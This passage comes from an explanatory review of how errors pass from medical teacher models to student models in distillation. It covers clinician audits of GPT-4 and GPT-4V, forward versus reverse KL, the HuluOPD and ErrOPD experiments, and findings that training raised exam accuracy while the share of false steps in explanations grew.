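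In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis, a rare and severe form of the disease, but failed to recognize that two skin lesions shown from different angles had the same cause. Omissions also counted as flaws, and some may have resulted from the prompt's instruction to be concise.

A model can sometimes guess a diagnosis from the text that comes with an image. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* cites a study in which GPT-4V's accuracy was 8.3 percent with images alone and 29.1 percent with added context. The same study found that GPT-4V often fabricated findings. An image description in a training item may therefore include findings that usually accompany a diagnosis, whether or not they are visible in that patient's image.

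### GPT-4's wrong answers to exam questions

To study wrong answers, Roy, Khatua and colleagues (2024, *Beyond Accuracy*) asked GPT-4 in August 2023 to answer questions from the MedQA training set and explain why it rejected the other options. Developers also use this set to produce explanations for student models. Of the 5,072 answers collected, 919 (18.1 percent) were wrong.

Roy and colleagues recruited 44 people with degrees in medicine or related fields to annotate 300 of these answers, and three people read each one. About half of the annotators had taken or passed the US medical licensing exam. The most common errors were sticking with a wrong diagnosis, drawing an incorrect or vague conclusion, and making a medical claim without proper support.

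In one question, a boy had the symptoms of new type 1 diabetes. GPT-4 wrote that the body's total potassium is usually high in diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of the disease. It is usually low, even when a blood test looks normal. Insulin moves potassium from the blood into the cells, and a doctor who doesn't expect the drop may fail to replace the potassium.

The annotators judged about 29 percent of GPT-4's answers reasonable, even though it had chosen the wrong option every time. Some of these questions may have had two defensible answers, and two annotators disputed the answer key. In other cases, GPT-4's explanation may just have been persuasive enough to convince a trained reader.

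In January 2024, Roy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 919 questions it had missed a second time, and it got about 705 of them (76.7 percent) wrong again. If its errors had been random, with an 18 percent chance on every question, it would have missed about 166. So most of these errors were tied to particular questions, although a few may reflect faulty answer keys, and the second wrong answer may not have been the same as the first. GPT-4 is an old model now, and its error rate isn't a guide to current teachers, but asking a teacher the same questions twice is still an easy way to find out how much of its error is systematic.

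### Eight types of clinical error

The audits use different categories, but most of the clinical problems they describe fit into the table below. The first three examples come from Roy and colleagues and the next two from Jin and colleagues. The last three are illustrations.

| Type | Clinical example | Likely to be systematic? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Total body potassium is usually high in diabetic ketoacidosis | Often |
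| Unsafe advice | A man with diabetes, a history of smoking and discomfort on exertion doesn't need a cardiac stress test | Depends on the error behind it |
| Invented finding | The patient has high blood pressure, which the case never mentioned | The habit is, but the details vary |
| Misread image | Two lesions with the same cause appear to be unrelated | Often, for particular structures |
| Omission | The answer names the right eye condition but gives no sound reason for ruling out a similar one with a different cause | Often, if the prompt or source encourages it |
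| Wrong for the country or clinic | A patient at a rural clinic with no scanner needs a CT scan within the hour | Yes |
| Outdated guidance | Uncomplicated gonorrhea in the United States requires azithromycin as well as ceftriaxone | Yes |
| Demographic bias | A rash is described only as red, though it may look purple or brown on dark skin | Yes |

Outdated guidance is likely to be systematic because old recommendations remain in textbooks, articles and web pages for years after they change. A model that learned the old version from thousands of documents will tend to repeat it in every sample. Advice that doesn't fit the country or clinic can have a similar cause if most of the training text describes well-equipped hospitals. The prompt can add to the problem. The clinicians on the *MeditronFO* panel had US-centric phrasing removed from the prompts before the final questions were generated,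 since it could have influenced every question.

Demographic bias is probably the hardest of the eight to detect by reading items one at a time. Each description of a red rash may be correct for its patient, but the dataset contains hardly any rashes of any other color. None of the audits described here had a category for demographic bias. To measure it, researchers could count how often each patient group appears in the data, or give the teacher pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex, age or ethnicity and have clinicians compare the answers.

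Invented findings can vary more between answers. A teacher may add high blood pressure to a case once and a fever the next time, so a majority vote could remove either detail. But developers usually train on complete answers, and the answer they keep may contain a different invention. Models often misread images more consistently. The five newer models that Oli and colleagues tested were all weak on landmarks, so even if different models agreed on a landmark, that would be poor evidence that it is correct.

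Unsafe advice is defined by its consequence, unlike the other error types. In the stress test example, GPT-4 recommended a CT scan of the abdomen and wrote that there was no evidence of heart disease, even though the man had diabetes and narrowed leg arteries. Whether such advice recurs depends on why the model gave it. Developers still have reason to count it separately, because a wrong dose is likely to hurt a patient, unlike a wrong date in a drug's history, even though both are factual errors.

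### Why the rates can't be ranked

The error rate of about 70 percent for GPT-4o's image descriptions is not directly comparable with the 16.7 percent rejection rate for the *MeditronFO* items. Khanal and colleagues counted any description with at least one false sentence, while the clinician who read the *MeditronFO* items decided whether to reject each item as a whole. Counted by question, GPT-4o's error rate on the endoscopy images was about 14 percent. Longer texts also have more room for mistakes, so a teacher model that writes more can have a higher share of flawed answers without making more errors per statement.

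The researchers also selected items differently. Roy and colleagues had people annotate only wrong answers, whereas the 35.5 percent from Jin and colleagues applies only to right answers. Neither figure is the share of all GPT-4 explanations that contain an error.

The choice of reviewer matters too. Jin and colleagues had additional physicians judge 34 of the internal medicine cases. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.47 for the image descriptions and 0.70 for the reasoning. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations (rank correlation 0.92). Each physician read different cases, so the specialties themselves may account for some of this. The correlation is still a good reason to be careful with low error rates, because a reviewer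 who doesn't know the correct answer may miss errors.

Large reviews have the same problem. In *SafeMed-R1* (2026), 160 physicians helped review 362,130 candidate items. Only 0.44 percent of the items with complete scoring records received the lowest score for medical accuracy. Counting only those items as failures is much stricter than counting every item with a false sentence, so the low figure doesn't show that the teacher was more accurate than GPT-4o.

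A fair comparison of two teachers would require the same clinicians to review both teachers' answers to the same questions, using one definition of an error and without knowing which teacher wrote each answer.

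## How a student model takes over its teacher's errors

A student model's error rate can differ from its teacher's, because training can remove some of the teacher's errors, pass others on unchanged and make some more frequent. If a clinician rejects one in six of the teacher's items, for example, a student trained on them won't necessarily be wrong one time in six. What happens to an error depends mainly on how consistently the teacher makes it and whether the student has any other source of information.

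### Why the loss is lowest for a copy of the teacher

Fine-tuning makes each fragment of the teacher's text a little more likely. To see where this leads, take one request, x, and average the loss over every answer the teacher might write:

L = −Σ p_T(a | x) log p_S(a | x)

- a is one complete answer, including any reasoning trace, and Σ adds up the terms for all possible answers.
- p_T(a | x) is the probability that the teacher writes that answer.
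- p_S(a | x) is the probability that the student would write it.

Adding and subtracting the same quantity, Σ p_T(a | x) log p_T(a | x), splits the loss into two parts:

L = −Σ p_T(a | x) log p_T(a | x) + Σ p_T(a | x) log [p_T(a | x) / p_S(a | x)]

The first part of the loss is the teacher's entropy, which measures how much its answers vary. It doesn't depend on the student, so training can't change it. The second part is the KL divergence from teacher to student, which measures how far apart their probabilities are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when both models give every answer the same probability. The loss is therefore lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, even where the teacher is wrong, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer.

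Suppose a teacher adds the outdated azithromycin to ceftriaxone in 80 percent of its answers about uncomplicated gonorrhea, and gives ceftriaxone alone in the other 20 percent. Three possible students would have these losses:

| Student | Answers that add azithromycin | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher exactly | 80% | 0.50 |
| Almost always gives the outdated treatment | 99% | 0.93 |
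| Almost always gives the current treatment | 1% | 3.69 |

The student with the best medicine has the highest loss, so training would push it toward the outdated treatment.

Filtering can improve the answers the student copies. If developers keep only the answers that match a reference label, p_T describes those remaining answers, which may still contain errors in what Jiang and colleagues call the "local medical claims" behind a diagnosis.

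A falling loss is evidence that the student is getting closer to the teacher, but not necessarily to the truth. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) separates the two by tracking the errors between the true task, the teacher and the student. A student can perform badly because it is too small to match a good teacher or because it has matched a bad one, and these cases are hard to tell apart from the training loss. Developers need to know which it is, because a larger student would help in the first case but would only copy the bad teacher more precisely in the second.

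### Random errors can cancel out

Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that a teacher is wrong 10 percent of the time. If its errors are random, each of its answers has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If they are systematic, the teacher is always wrong on 10 percent of topics and always right on the rest. Suppose also that the student learns whichever answer the teacher gives most often.

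| Teacher's answers per question | Student's error rate, random errors | Student's error rate, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 10% |

Suppose a teacher model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a student model sees 11 of its answers to each question and learns the most common one. If the errors are random, the student would learn a wrong answer only when at least six of the 11 are wrong, which happens for about three questions in 10,000. If the errors are systematic, so that the teacher gets the same questions wrong in the same way every time, the student would learn the wrong answer to 1,000 questions in 10,000, however much data it saw.

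This example is idealized because it assumes that the student has enough capacity to learn every majority answer. Real medical questions often have more than two possible answers, and most datasets don't contain 11 answers to the same question. But a student can learn from similar questions, such as 11 gonorrhea cases that differ only in the patient's age and symptoms, so some of the same averaging can still happen.

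Many real errors lie between these extremes. If the teacher adds azithromycin 60 percent of the time, a majority vote over 11 answers will be wrong about 75 percent of the time, and this rate approaches 100 percent as the number of answers grows. A student that always gives its most likely answer can therefore make an error more often than its teacher.

Whether a student repeats its teacher's random errors also depends on how its answers are chosen. A student that perfectly copied the teacher with random errors would still give the wrong answer a probability of 10 percent. It would avoid the error if it always gave its most likely answer, but not if the software drew answers at random according to their probabilities, as chat assistants often do.

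Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, tested how students take over a teacher's errors, using an error whose rate they controlled. Their language models had to score eight items, such as products in a shop, and return a list. They fine-tuned the teachers to leave out the last item about 20 percent of the time. The students almost never made this mistake before training, but after ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' text they left out the last item in 19 to 23 percent of sampled answers, so students learn how often to make an error as well as the error itself.

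In the same experiments, Qwen3 students could make the error as often as the teacher in sampled answers, while nearly all their most likely answers were valid lists. A test of only the most likely answers would have missed the problem. Other model families showed some decline on such a test, so it can sometimes reveal the error, but not reliably.

At least some of the errors of recent medical teacher models are systematic. GPT-4 again missed about three quarters of the exam questions it had first answered wrong, and *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) found repeatable mistakes in newer models. Of the 7,010 mistakes it started with, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 3,390. Medical experts validated 211 different mistakes from this group, and 12 models then answered questions based on them. Three versions of GPT-5 did best, with at least 39 percent correct,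 while GPT-4o and Mistral Large scored 15 percent or less.

The test contains only mistakes that strong models had already repeated, so these scores aren't general error rates. But they show that models from different companies can fail on the same questions, so mixing several teachers won't necessarily cancel their errors. Newer GPT-5 versions passed some questions that older ones had failed, which is evidence that better teachers can remove some systematic errors.

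### HuluOPD: counting the errors that students copied

The most direct measurement of inherited errors in medicine comes from models that interpret images. In *HuluOPD*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller students, each on all five of a set of specialist teachers with eight or nine billion parameters. The teachers covered ultrasound, tissue slides, dental images, photographs of the back of the eye, and optical coherence tomography, which produces cross-sections of the retina. The students were HuluMed-4B, a medical model with about four billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, a general model with fewer than one billion.

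In the first stage of training, the students learned from 80,000 answers written by the teachers. In the second, each student wrote its own answers to about 344,000 image questions, and the teacher for each image type gave its probabilities for each next word fragment. Training moved the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, mainly by reducing the KL divergence from teacher to student. Neither stage used reference answers, so training could not correct the teachers' errors.

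Zhang and colleagues then divided the test questions into 97,001 that the teachers answered correctly and 27,348 that they got wrong. The averages and error shares they report imply roughly these accuracies:

| Student | Teacher right, before training | Teacher right, after | Teacher wrong, before training | Teacher wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuluMed-4B | 67% | 87% | 28% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 61% | 83% | 26% | 18% |

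In Zhang and colleagues' study, each student gained about 20,000 correct answers where its teacher was right and lost about 2,000 where its teacher was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 58.3 to 72.9 percent for HuluMed-4B and from 53.6 to 68.9 percent for Qwen3.5-0.8B, compared with 77.7 percent for the teachers.

The students also became more likely to make the same mistakes as their teachers. When both were wrong, HuluMed-4B chose the teacher's wrong option in 72 percent of cases, up from 55 percent before training. The figure for Qwen3.5-0.8B rose from 44 to 65 percent. Some overlap would occur without copying, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer and a misleading image can cause any model to err, so the evidence that students inherited errors is the increase in overlap after training.

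These percentages are hard to compare because the students were wrong on different questions before and after training. Counting all the questions the teachers missed avoids this problem. If the published percentages apply to all of them, HuluMed-4B gave the teacher's exact wrong answer to about 57 percent of them after training, up from 40 percent before. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the share rose from about a third to just over half.

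After training, 64 percent of HuluMed-4B's errors and 58 percent of Qwen3.5-0.8B's were on questions the teachers also missed, up from 38 and 35 percent. This is weaker evidence of copying, since the share would rise even if the students had only improved on questions the teachers got right. But it suggests that more training with the same teachers would not correct most of the remaining errors.

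A better teacher would probably help more. Across 87 source datasets, HuluMed-4B gained about 0.7 points for every point of the teacher's initial lead over it, and Qwen3.5-0.8B gained about 0.6. On datasets where the teacher had no lead, the students gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger specialists should produce stronger students, which supports improving the teacher.

These numbers may not apply to text from a general frontier model. The teachers were fairly small models specialized in imaging, and Zhang and colleagues had trained four of the five themselves. A stronger teacher would have fewer errors to pass on, but its students might copy a larger or smaller share of them. The study trained each student only once, and these comparisons scored only final answers, so they didn't count false statements in the explanations. The students gave their most likely answers,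 so the test could have missed random errors like those in the list experiment.

### Are mistakes easier to copy than correct answers?

HuluOPD did not compare students of the same type taught by different teachers on the same images, so some of the shared errors could come from questions that are hard for every model. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) makes this comparison in a physics experiment that used six teachers to train five small models to recognize sprays of particles from top quarks. The students copied even mistakes that only their own teacher made, which general difficulty can't explain.

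A student can copy its teacher's errors and still become more accurate overall. In all 30 combinations of teacher and student, the student had a higher overall accuracy score than it did without a teacher. Better teachers helped more. At one standard setting, the average improvement in rejecting other particles was 9 percent with the weakest teacher and 40 percent with the strongest.

For *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. They compared students with control models that had no teacher or learned from a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability. In many cases the students resembled their teachers only slightly more than the controls did. Where the resemblance was clearly stronger, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's wrong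 answers than on its right ones.

In one image test, students' agreement with their teacher rose by about 12 percentage points on wrong answers, far more than on right answers. The students got 64.2 percent right, barely more than the 64.0 percent for models without a teacher. The best models trained with an uninformative teacher, which gave every class equal probability, got 65.7 percent. Equal probabilities can help by discouraging overconfidence, so an improvement after distillation doesn't prove that the student learned the teacher's knowledge.

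This seems to conflict with the tenfold advantage in HuluOPD because the studies measure different things. Mason-Williams and colleagues mostly used students that could nearly match their teachers' accuracy by learning from the labels alone. Such a student already agrees with its teacher on most correct answers, so any further agreement would come mostly from sharing the teacher's mistakes. The HuluOPD students started almost 20 points or more behind their teachers and had no labels, so they had many correct answers left to learn. A medical student model that is already nearly as good as its teacher would probably gain less and could still take on new errors.

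### Some training methods pass on errors more slowly

The derivation above uses the KL divergence from teacher to student, often called forward KL. Some developers instead use reverse KL, which averages over the answers the student writes:

KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σ p_S(a | x) log [p_S(a | x) / p_T(a | x)]

This version is also zero only when the student matches the teacher, but in practice it can take much longer to pass on an error that the student rarely makes. The student has to write the wrong answer, or at least give it some probability, before training can make that answer more common.

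The *ErrOPD* experiments compared forward and reverse KL. In both cases, the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied feedback, as in the second stage of HuluOPD. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the rate of missing last items by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points. In Li and colleagues' simplified calculation, the initial push toward the error is about 50 times stronger with forward KL than with reverse KL when the teacher makes the error 20 percent of the time and the student 0.07 percent.

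To test this explanation, they increased the reverse-KL update to the size of the forward-KL update, but only at the point where the student either ends the list early or continues it. The student then learned the error. This is good evidence that the size of the update at that point explains much of the difference, although the simplified calculation wrongly predicted how quickly the error would spread.

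Reverse KL delays the error but doesn't reliably prevent it. When training lasted five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students learned the error at about the teacher's rate. Students that already made the error in as few as 0.1 to 0.3 percent of their answers could pick it up within the original 42 steps. An error can also spread through a related, more common decision. In one experiment, the teacher corrected a student's habit of making lists too long, and the student began to make some too short.

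How well reverse KL protects against a medical error may depend heavily on whether the student already makes that error. A model that has read old guidelines probably already recommends azithromycin some of the time, so reverse KL may offer little protection. It may protect better against a mistake that the student would never make on its own. The experiments mainly used formatting errors and a few errors in database queries, so we don't know how well the results apply to a mistaken medical belief, which can influence many words in an answer.

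### When a student can beat its teacher

If a teacher model's mistakes are random, a student that gives its most likely answer can be right more often than a teacher that samples a single answer. The teacher could get a similar benefit by answering several times and taking the majority, but that would take more computation for every patient question. Vitabile and colleagues describe the teacher's ability as a ceiling on the student's, which would be right if training made the student an exact copy and both models sampled their answers in the same way.

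A student can also start with knowledge its teacher lacks, as MedPsy's student did for the PubMedQA questions. Fine-tuning usually stops before the student matches the teacher on every question, so the student can keep some of what it knew. That earlier knowledge helps most when the training data doesn't repeatedly contradict it.

A student that also learns from true labels can outperform its teacher. In the particle physics experiment, all five students of the weakest teacher did so. Their training gave 70 percent of the weight to the teacher's probabilities and 30 percent to the true labels. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the labels and to a smoothing effect from the teacher's probabilities. Expert labels in a medical dataset could also help a student outperform its teacher.

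There is also evidence from machine translation that students can recover from noisy data. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained large teachers on existing translations and smaller students on the teachers' translations. On training examples where the original translation was poor, the students' translations had higher automatic quality scores than those of both the teachers and same-sized models trained on the original data. The errors in these poor translations were varied enough that the students could ignore many of them and learn more general patterns.

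### When a student is worse than its teacher

The same translation students hallucinated more than comparable models trained without a teacher, even though they translated better on average. Dankers and Raunak measured two forms of extreme failure. In an oscillatory hallucination, the model repeats a pair of words at least ten times. In a natural hallucination, it gives the same translation for at least five different source sentences.

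| Failure | Increase compared with the same-size model | Student compared with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory hallucination | 31% | More frequent |
| Natural hallucination | 13.8% | Less frequent |

These are relative increases in rare failures, so the 31 percent figure is not the share of translations that were hallucinations. The change in oscillatory hallucinations varied widely between language pairs, and Polish to English showed no increase. Still, these results are evidence that average quality can improve while a rare, serious failure becomes more common.

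Some failures came from the student memorizing the teacher's text. One source sentence mentioned the electrical industry in the Dominican Republic and ended with the name of a website. When the researchers removed the website from the source, the student still added it to the translation, though the teacher did not. A student model trained on medical text could similarly learn to add a finding that often appeared in the teacher's answers, even when it was missing from the new patient's case.

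Dankers and Raunak reduced these problems by fine-tuning the teachers for another 200 steps before using them to generate the training data. They fine-tuned on examples where the teacher was confident and had closely reproduced the original translation. Oscillatory hallucinations fell by 55 percent in the teachers and 59 percent in the students, while the main translation scores changed little. The same amount of training on random examples did not reduce these hallucinations.

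This method might not work if the teacher model is confident about outdated medical advice. A developer would need to use correct, up-to-date answers to choose the medical examples.

Students can also rely on misleading clues more than their teachers do. A classifier might learn to recognize a water bird by the water behind it and fail when the bird is on land. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) studied several techniques for preventing this reliance in image and language models. It compared accuracy on familiar data with accuracy on examples where the misleading clue didn't work.

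The students often had a larger gap between their performance on familiar data and on harder examples than their teachers did. Compared with models of the same size that had no teacher, they did better on the familiar data but about the same on the harder examples. A small student may learn a simple clue more easily than the features its teacher uses to avoid being misled. In medicine, such a student could score well on standard cases but fail on an unusual patient with the same disease.

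A larger teacher didn't always help. For one very small student, switching to a larger teacher increased the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the student couldn't learn everything the larger teacher could teach. Some students correctly answered questions their teachers missed, so students don't inevitably copy a teacher's bias.

They also tested three ways to bring the students' behavior closer to the teachers'. On average, better training data reduced the difference between the students' gap and the teachers' by 4.5 points, training a series of progressively smaller students reduced it by 2.8, and starting the student with some of the teacher's parameters reduced it by 1.2. Better data helped most, presumably because it weakened the misleading clues that both models were learning from.

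### Using the teacher to estimate the student's mistakes

More text from the same teacher doesn't remove a systematic error, but true labels can make a biased teacher useful in another way. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, propose that the teacher should estimate how wrong the student is instead of giving it answers to copy. Their method has four steps:

1. The student makes predictions for examples with known correct answers.
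2. Developers calculate the student's error on each example.
3. They train the teacher to predict these errors and use it to estimate the student's errors on new, unlabeled examples.
4. They adjust the student to reduce the estimated errors, and repeat.

For example, suppose the correct dose is 100 mg, but the teacher always underestimates numbers by 20 percent. A student that copies the teacher learns 80 mg, however many examples it sees. With the new method, the teacher estimates the student's error instead. A student that starts at zero is 100 mg too low. The teacher estimates this error as 80 mg, so the student moves to 80 mg. The remaining error is 20 mg, which the teacher estimates as 16 mg, so the student moves to 96 mg. The next correction brings it to 99.2 mg. The teacher still underestimates by 20 percent, but this bias now affects only the remaining error.

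Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the difference can be large. For a particular class of statistical models with a biased teacher, direct copying leaves an error that doesn't shrink with more labeled data, even when the student is tuned optimally. With their method, the error falls toward zero at the fastest rate any method can achieve in that setting, up to a constant factor. They found a similar pattern in experiments with synthetic data, and also tested the method on photographs from ten categories.

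The method works only if the teacher can at least partly detect the student's error. If the teacher in the dose example estimated every error as zero, the student would never improve. The theorem also requires that the correct answers follow the same rule in the labeled and unlabeled examples, though the mix of cases may differ. Labels from before a guideline change would therefore teach the wrong correction.

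Nobody has shown that this method works for long medical answers. Subtracting 80 mg from 100 mg is easy, but a language model's error could be an omitted warning or a poor reason for a correct diagnosis. The teacher would also need retraining as the student changes, which may be expensive, or impossible if the teacher is proprietary. For many clinical questions, a qualified person would still have to provide the correct answers.

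## Why answers can improve while explanations get worse

A student model can also make mistakes that its teacher would not have made. The clearest medical evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who checked one student's explanations before and after it trained on a teacher's text. Training made the student better at choosing correct exam answers, but a larger share of the steps in its explanations were false.

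### How the audit worked

The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general model, and the student was Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. The teacher wrote two reasoning traces for each of the 10,178 training questions in MedQA. Jiang and colleagues kept only traces whose final answer matched the exam's, which gave the student 20,356 traces to imitate.

They then tested the original and trained versions of the student on 1,273 new MedQA questions. They measured accuracy, using a majority vote over 64 answers to each question, and calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For example, a model that is 80 percent confident on each of 100 questions but gets 70 right has a gap of 10 percentage points.

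To check the explanations, Jiang and colleagues split each trace into steps and used another large model, Kimi-K2.6, to judge each step separately. The judge received only the question, the options, the exam's answer and the step itself, so a persuasive overall argument couldn't affect how it labeled a false claim. They prompted it to ignore tone and confidence and to label the step correct, false or uncertain. The error rates below exclude uncertain steps.

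| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy with a vote over 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Calibration error | 9.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Steps judged false | 30.6% | 50.3% |

The published counts imply that, after training, the average explanation had more false steps (3.2, up from 2.4) and fewer correct ones (3.2, down from 5.6). Both changes raised the share of false steps. A developer who looked only at the first three rows would conclude that training had worked.

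Two clinicians then labeled the same 450 steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model had written them. Jiang and colleagues weighted the results to match the larger set of steps.

| Who judged the steps | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.3% | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| First clinician | 4.4% | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| Second clinician | 8.3% | 23.7% | 36.6% |

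The clinicians found fewer errors than Kimi-K2.6 in all three sets of steps, and a smaller gap between the two versions of the student (about 13 points, compared with 20). But they agreed that the teacher made the fewest errors and the trained student the most. In the trained student's steps, 48 of the 53 errors the first clinician found and 54 of the 56 the second found were medically false or clinically critical.

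### How a small shift wins the vote

Voted accuracy rose by more than nine points, although the correct option's average share of the votes rose by less than five. This can happen because a small shift can change the winner of a close vote. If the correct option has 28 votes and a wrong one has 30, moving two votes from the wrong option to the correct one makes the correct option win.

Most of the improvement came from questions where the student had already been close. The correct option ranked second on 196 questions before training, and rose to first on 123 of them. On another 48 questions, the student had never chosen the correct option in 64 attempts, and it answered only seven of these correctly after training. It also got 40 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

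So training mainly helped the student choose answers it was already close to choosing, which may not require much new medical knowledge. Its explanations still got worse on these questions. In the 500 questions that Jiang and colleagues analyzed this way, the rate of false steps rose by about 11 points where the correct option had ranked second before training.

### A false step behind a right answer

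On one question, both versions of the student correctly chose option D, and both wrote a step about option C. The original version's step was correct. The trained version's step treated an impaired ability to dilute urine as the same as an impaired ability to concentrate it, but the first can make a patient retain too much water and the second can make them lose too much. Kimi-K2.6 and both clinicians marked this step as false, but the mistake didn't affect the answer because the student rejected option C anyway.

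Explanations got worse on other questions too. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, 22.1 percent of steps were false before training and 37.5 percent afterward. On the 207 that both got wrong, the rate rose from 49.4 to 74.8 percent. A right answer is therefore some evidence that an explanation is sound, but far from a guarantee.

*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, describes a similar result in rheumatoid arthritis. A model diagnosed 95 percent of cases correctly, but experts found at least one clinically incorrect step in about 68 percent of its reasoning traces.

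A model can also reach an answer without depending much on the explanation it writes. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* by damaging models' written reasoning and having them continue from it. The typical change in accuracy was about zero. They also changed clinical details in the questions, such as replacing "acute" with "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

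Across the models whose explanations Xu and colleagues could read, 73 percent of such changes neither appeared in the explanation nor altered the answer. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians found that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5 percent of the edited questions they reviewed. But an explanation can still describe a different case from the one in the question. The experiment didn't measure how many of the explanations' medical claims were true, and most of the models were small.

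Good explanations don't guarantee good answers either. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), a clinical expert gave high ratings to model-written explanations about the risk of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, but training a model to write such explanations before its prediction made the predictions worse.

### Copied errors and new errors

Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from 30.6 percent to 50.3 percent after training, although its teacher's rate was only 17.3 percent. Becoming more like the teacher should have lowered the student's rate, so many of the false steps were probably new errors made by the student. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare each false step with the training text, so we don't know exactly how many were copied.

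The gonorrhea example shows the difference:

- Copied error: the teacher recommends adding azithromycin to ceftriaxone, and the student learns to recommend it too.
- New error: the teacher correctly explains why ceftriaxone is enough. The student learns to write this kind of explanation, but gives a false reason when it explains the treatment of another infection.

Correcting the teacher's text would remove the source of the first error but might not prevent the second, because in that case the text was already correct.

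Jiang and colleagues propose that the student learned the form of expert reasoning without all the knowledge behind it. An option letter does little to prevent this, because true and false explanations can end on the same letter. A phrase like "this option is less likely because" can appear in thousands of training traces, while a particular fact about the kidney may appear in only a few, so the student gets far more practice with the phrase. On a new question, it can begin a sentence the way an expert would and then complete it with something plausible but false.

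There is good evidence from other subjects that student models easily pick up the form of the reasoning they are trained on. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B originally reconsidered earlier steps in every trace. It was then trained on 40,000 traces, only 10.6 percent of which included such reconsideration, and its own rate fell to 12.6 percent.

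Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained students on math solutions that all ended in wrong answers. These students reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of students trained on correct solutions. They improved even on the problems whose wrong solutions they had studied, where a student with four billion parameters gained 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 for one trained on correct solutions. The students seem to have learned how to work through a problem without adopting most of the wrong answers. But Yu and colleagues scored final answers in these tests, so the students may still have learned to write false steps.

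*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, by Tang and Yang (2026), separates skills from facts more cleanly. Its "facts" were tables of random digits, so a model could only know an entry by memorizing it. Tang and Yang taught some teacher models extra tables and others a new skill, combining results from separate branches of a calculation. Students learned the skill well, solving 79 percent of problems with unfamiliar structures, but correctly answered only 13 percent of simple questions about the new tables.

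That result came from training with reverse KL on the student's own text. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, students learned many more of the facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text, as in the medical audit, is closer to forward KL, so Qwen3-8B could probably learn some medical facts from the teacher's traces. A more likely problem is that the test questions required facts that rarely or never appeared in the traces.

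*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) provides more direct evidence of new errors by examining questions that students answered correctly before training but missed afterward. On knowledge questions, students often invented facts when they should have been uncertain. On reasoning questions, some reached the right answer, started checking it unnecessarily and switched to a wrong one. When the teachers continued from the same partly written text, they stayed correct 89 to 95 percent of the time, so the students had not simply copied these mistakes from them.

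Another possibility is that the trained student decides on an answer first and then makes up reasons for it. Jiang and colleagues tested this by measuring how likely the student was to give its eventual answer at different points in the explanation. Before writing any steps, the original student gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the trained student. The trained student also settled on its answer later. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, though with an average of 0.64, the trained student is often already leaning toward its answer before it starts explaining.

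Steps with words such as "may" or "probably" were about 24 percentage points more likely to be false than other steps, both before and after training. But the amount of cautious language barely changed while errors became much more common, so the wording wouldn't alert a doctor to the increase.

### Explanations written toward a known answer

Some of the new errors may come from how the teacher handled difficult questions. When the teacher answered a question wrong five times in a row, Jiang and colleagues showed it the correct option and asked it to reason toward that option. They produced 870 traces this way, 4.3 percent of the total.

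They then trained another student without these traces. On the first 500 test questions, the average increase in false steps fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points. A small part of the data therefore accounted for about a quarter of the increase, although the reduction could be anywhere from 2.0 to 6.4 points. The removed traces also came from the questions the teacher found hardest, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the hints and how much from removing hard questions.

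In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write solutions to math problems with and without seeing the answer. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained a copy of the model on each set, using the same 935 problems in both conditions.

| What the model saw when it wrote the solutions | Later accuracy of the model trained on them |
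|---|---|
| The problem only | 95.1% |
| The answer, with an instruction to reason toward it | 78.9% |
| The answer, with an instruction to derive the result first | 90.7% |

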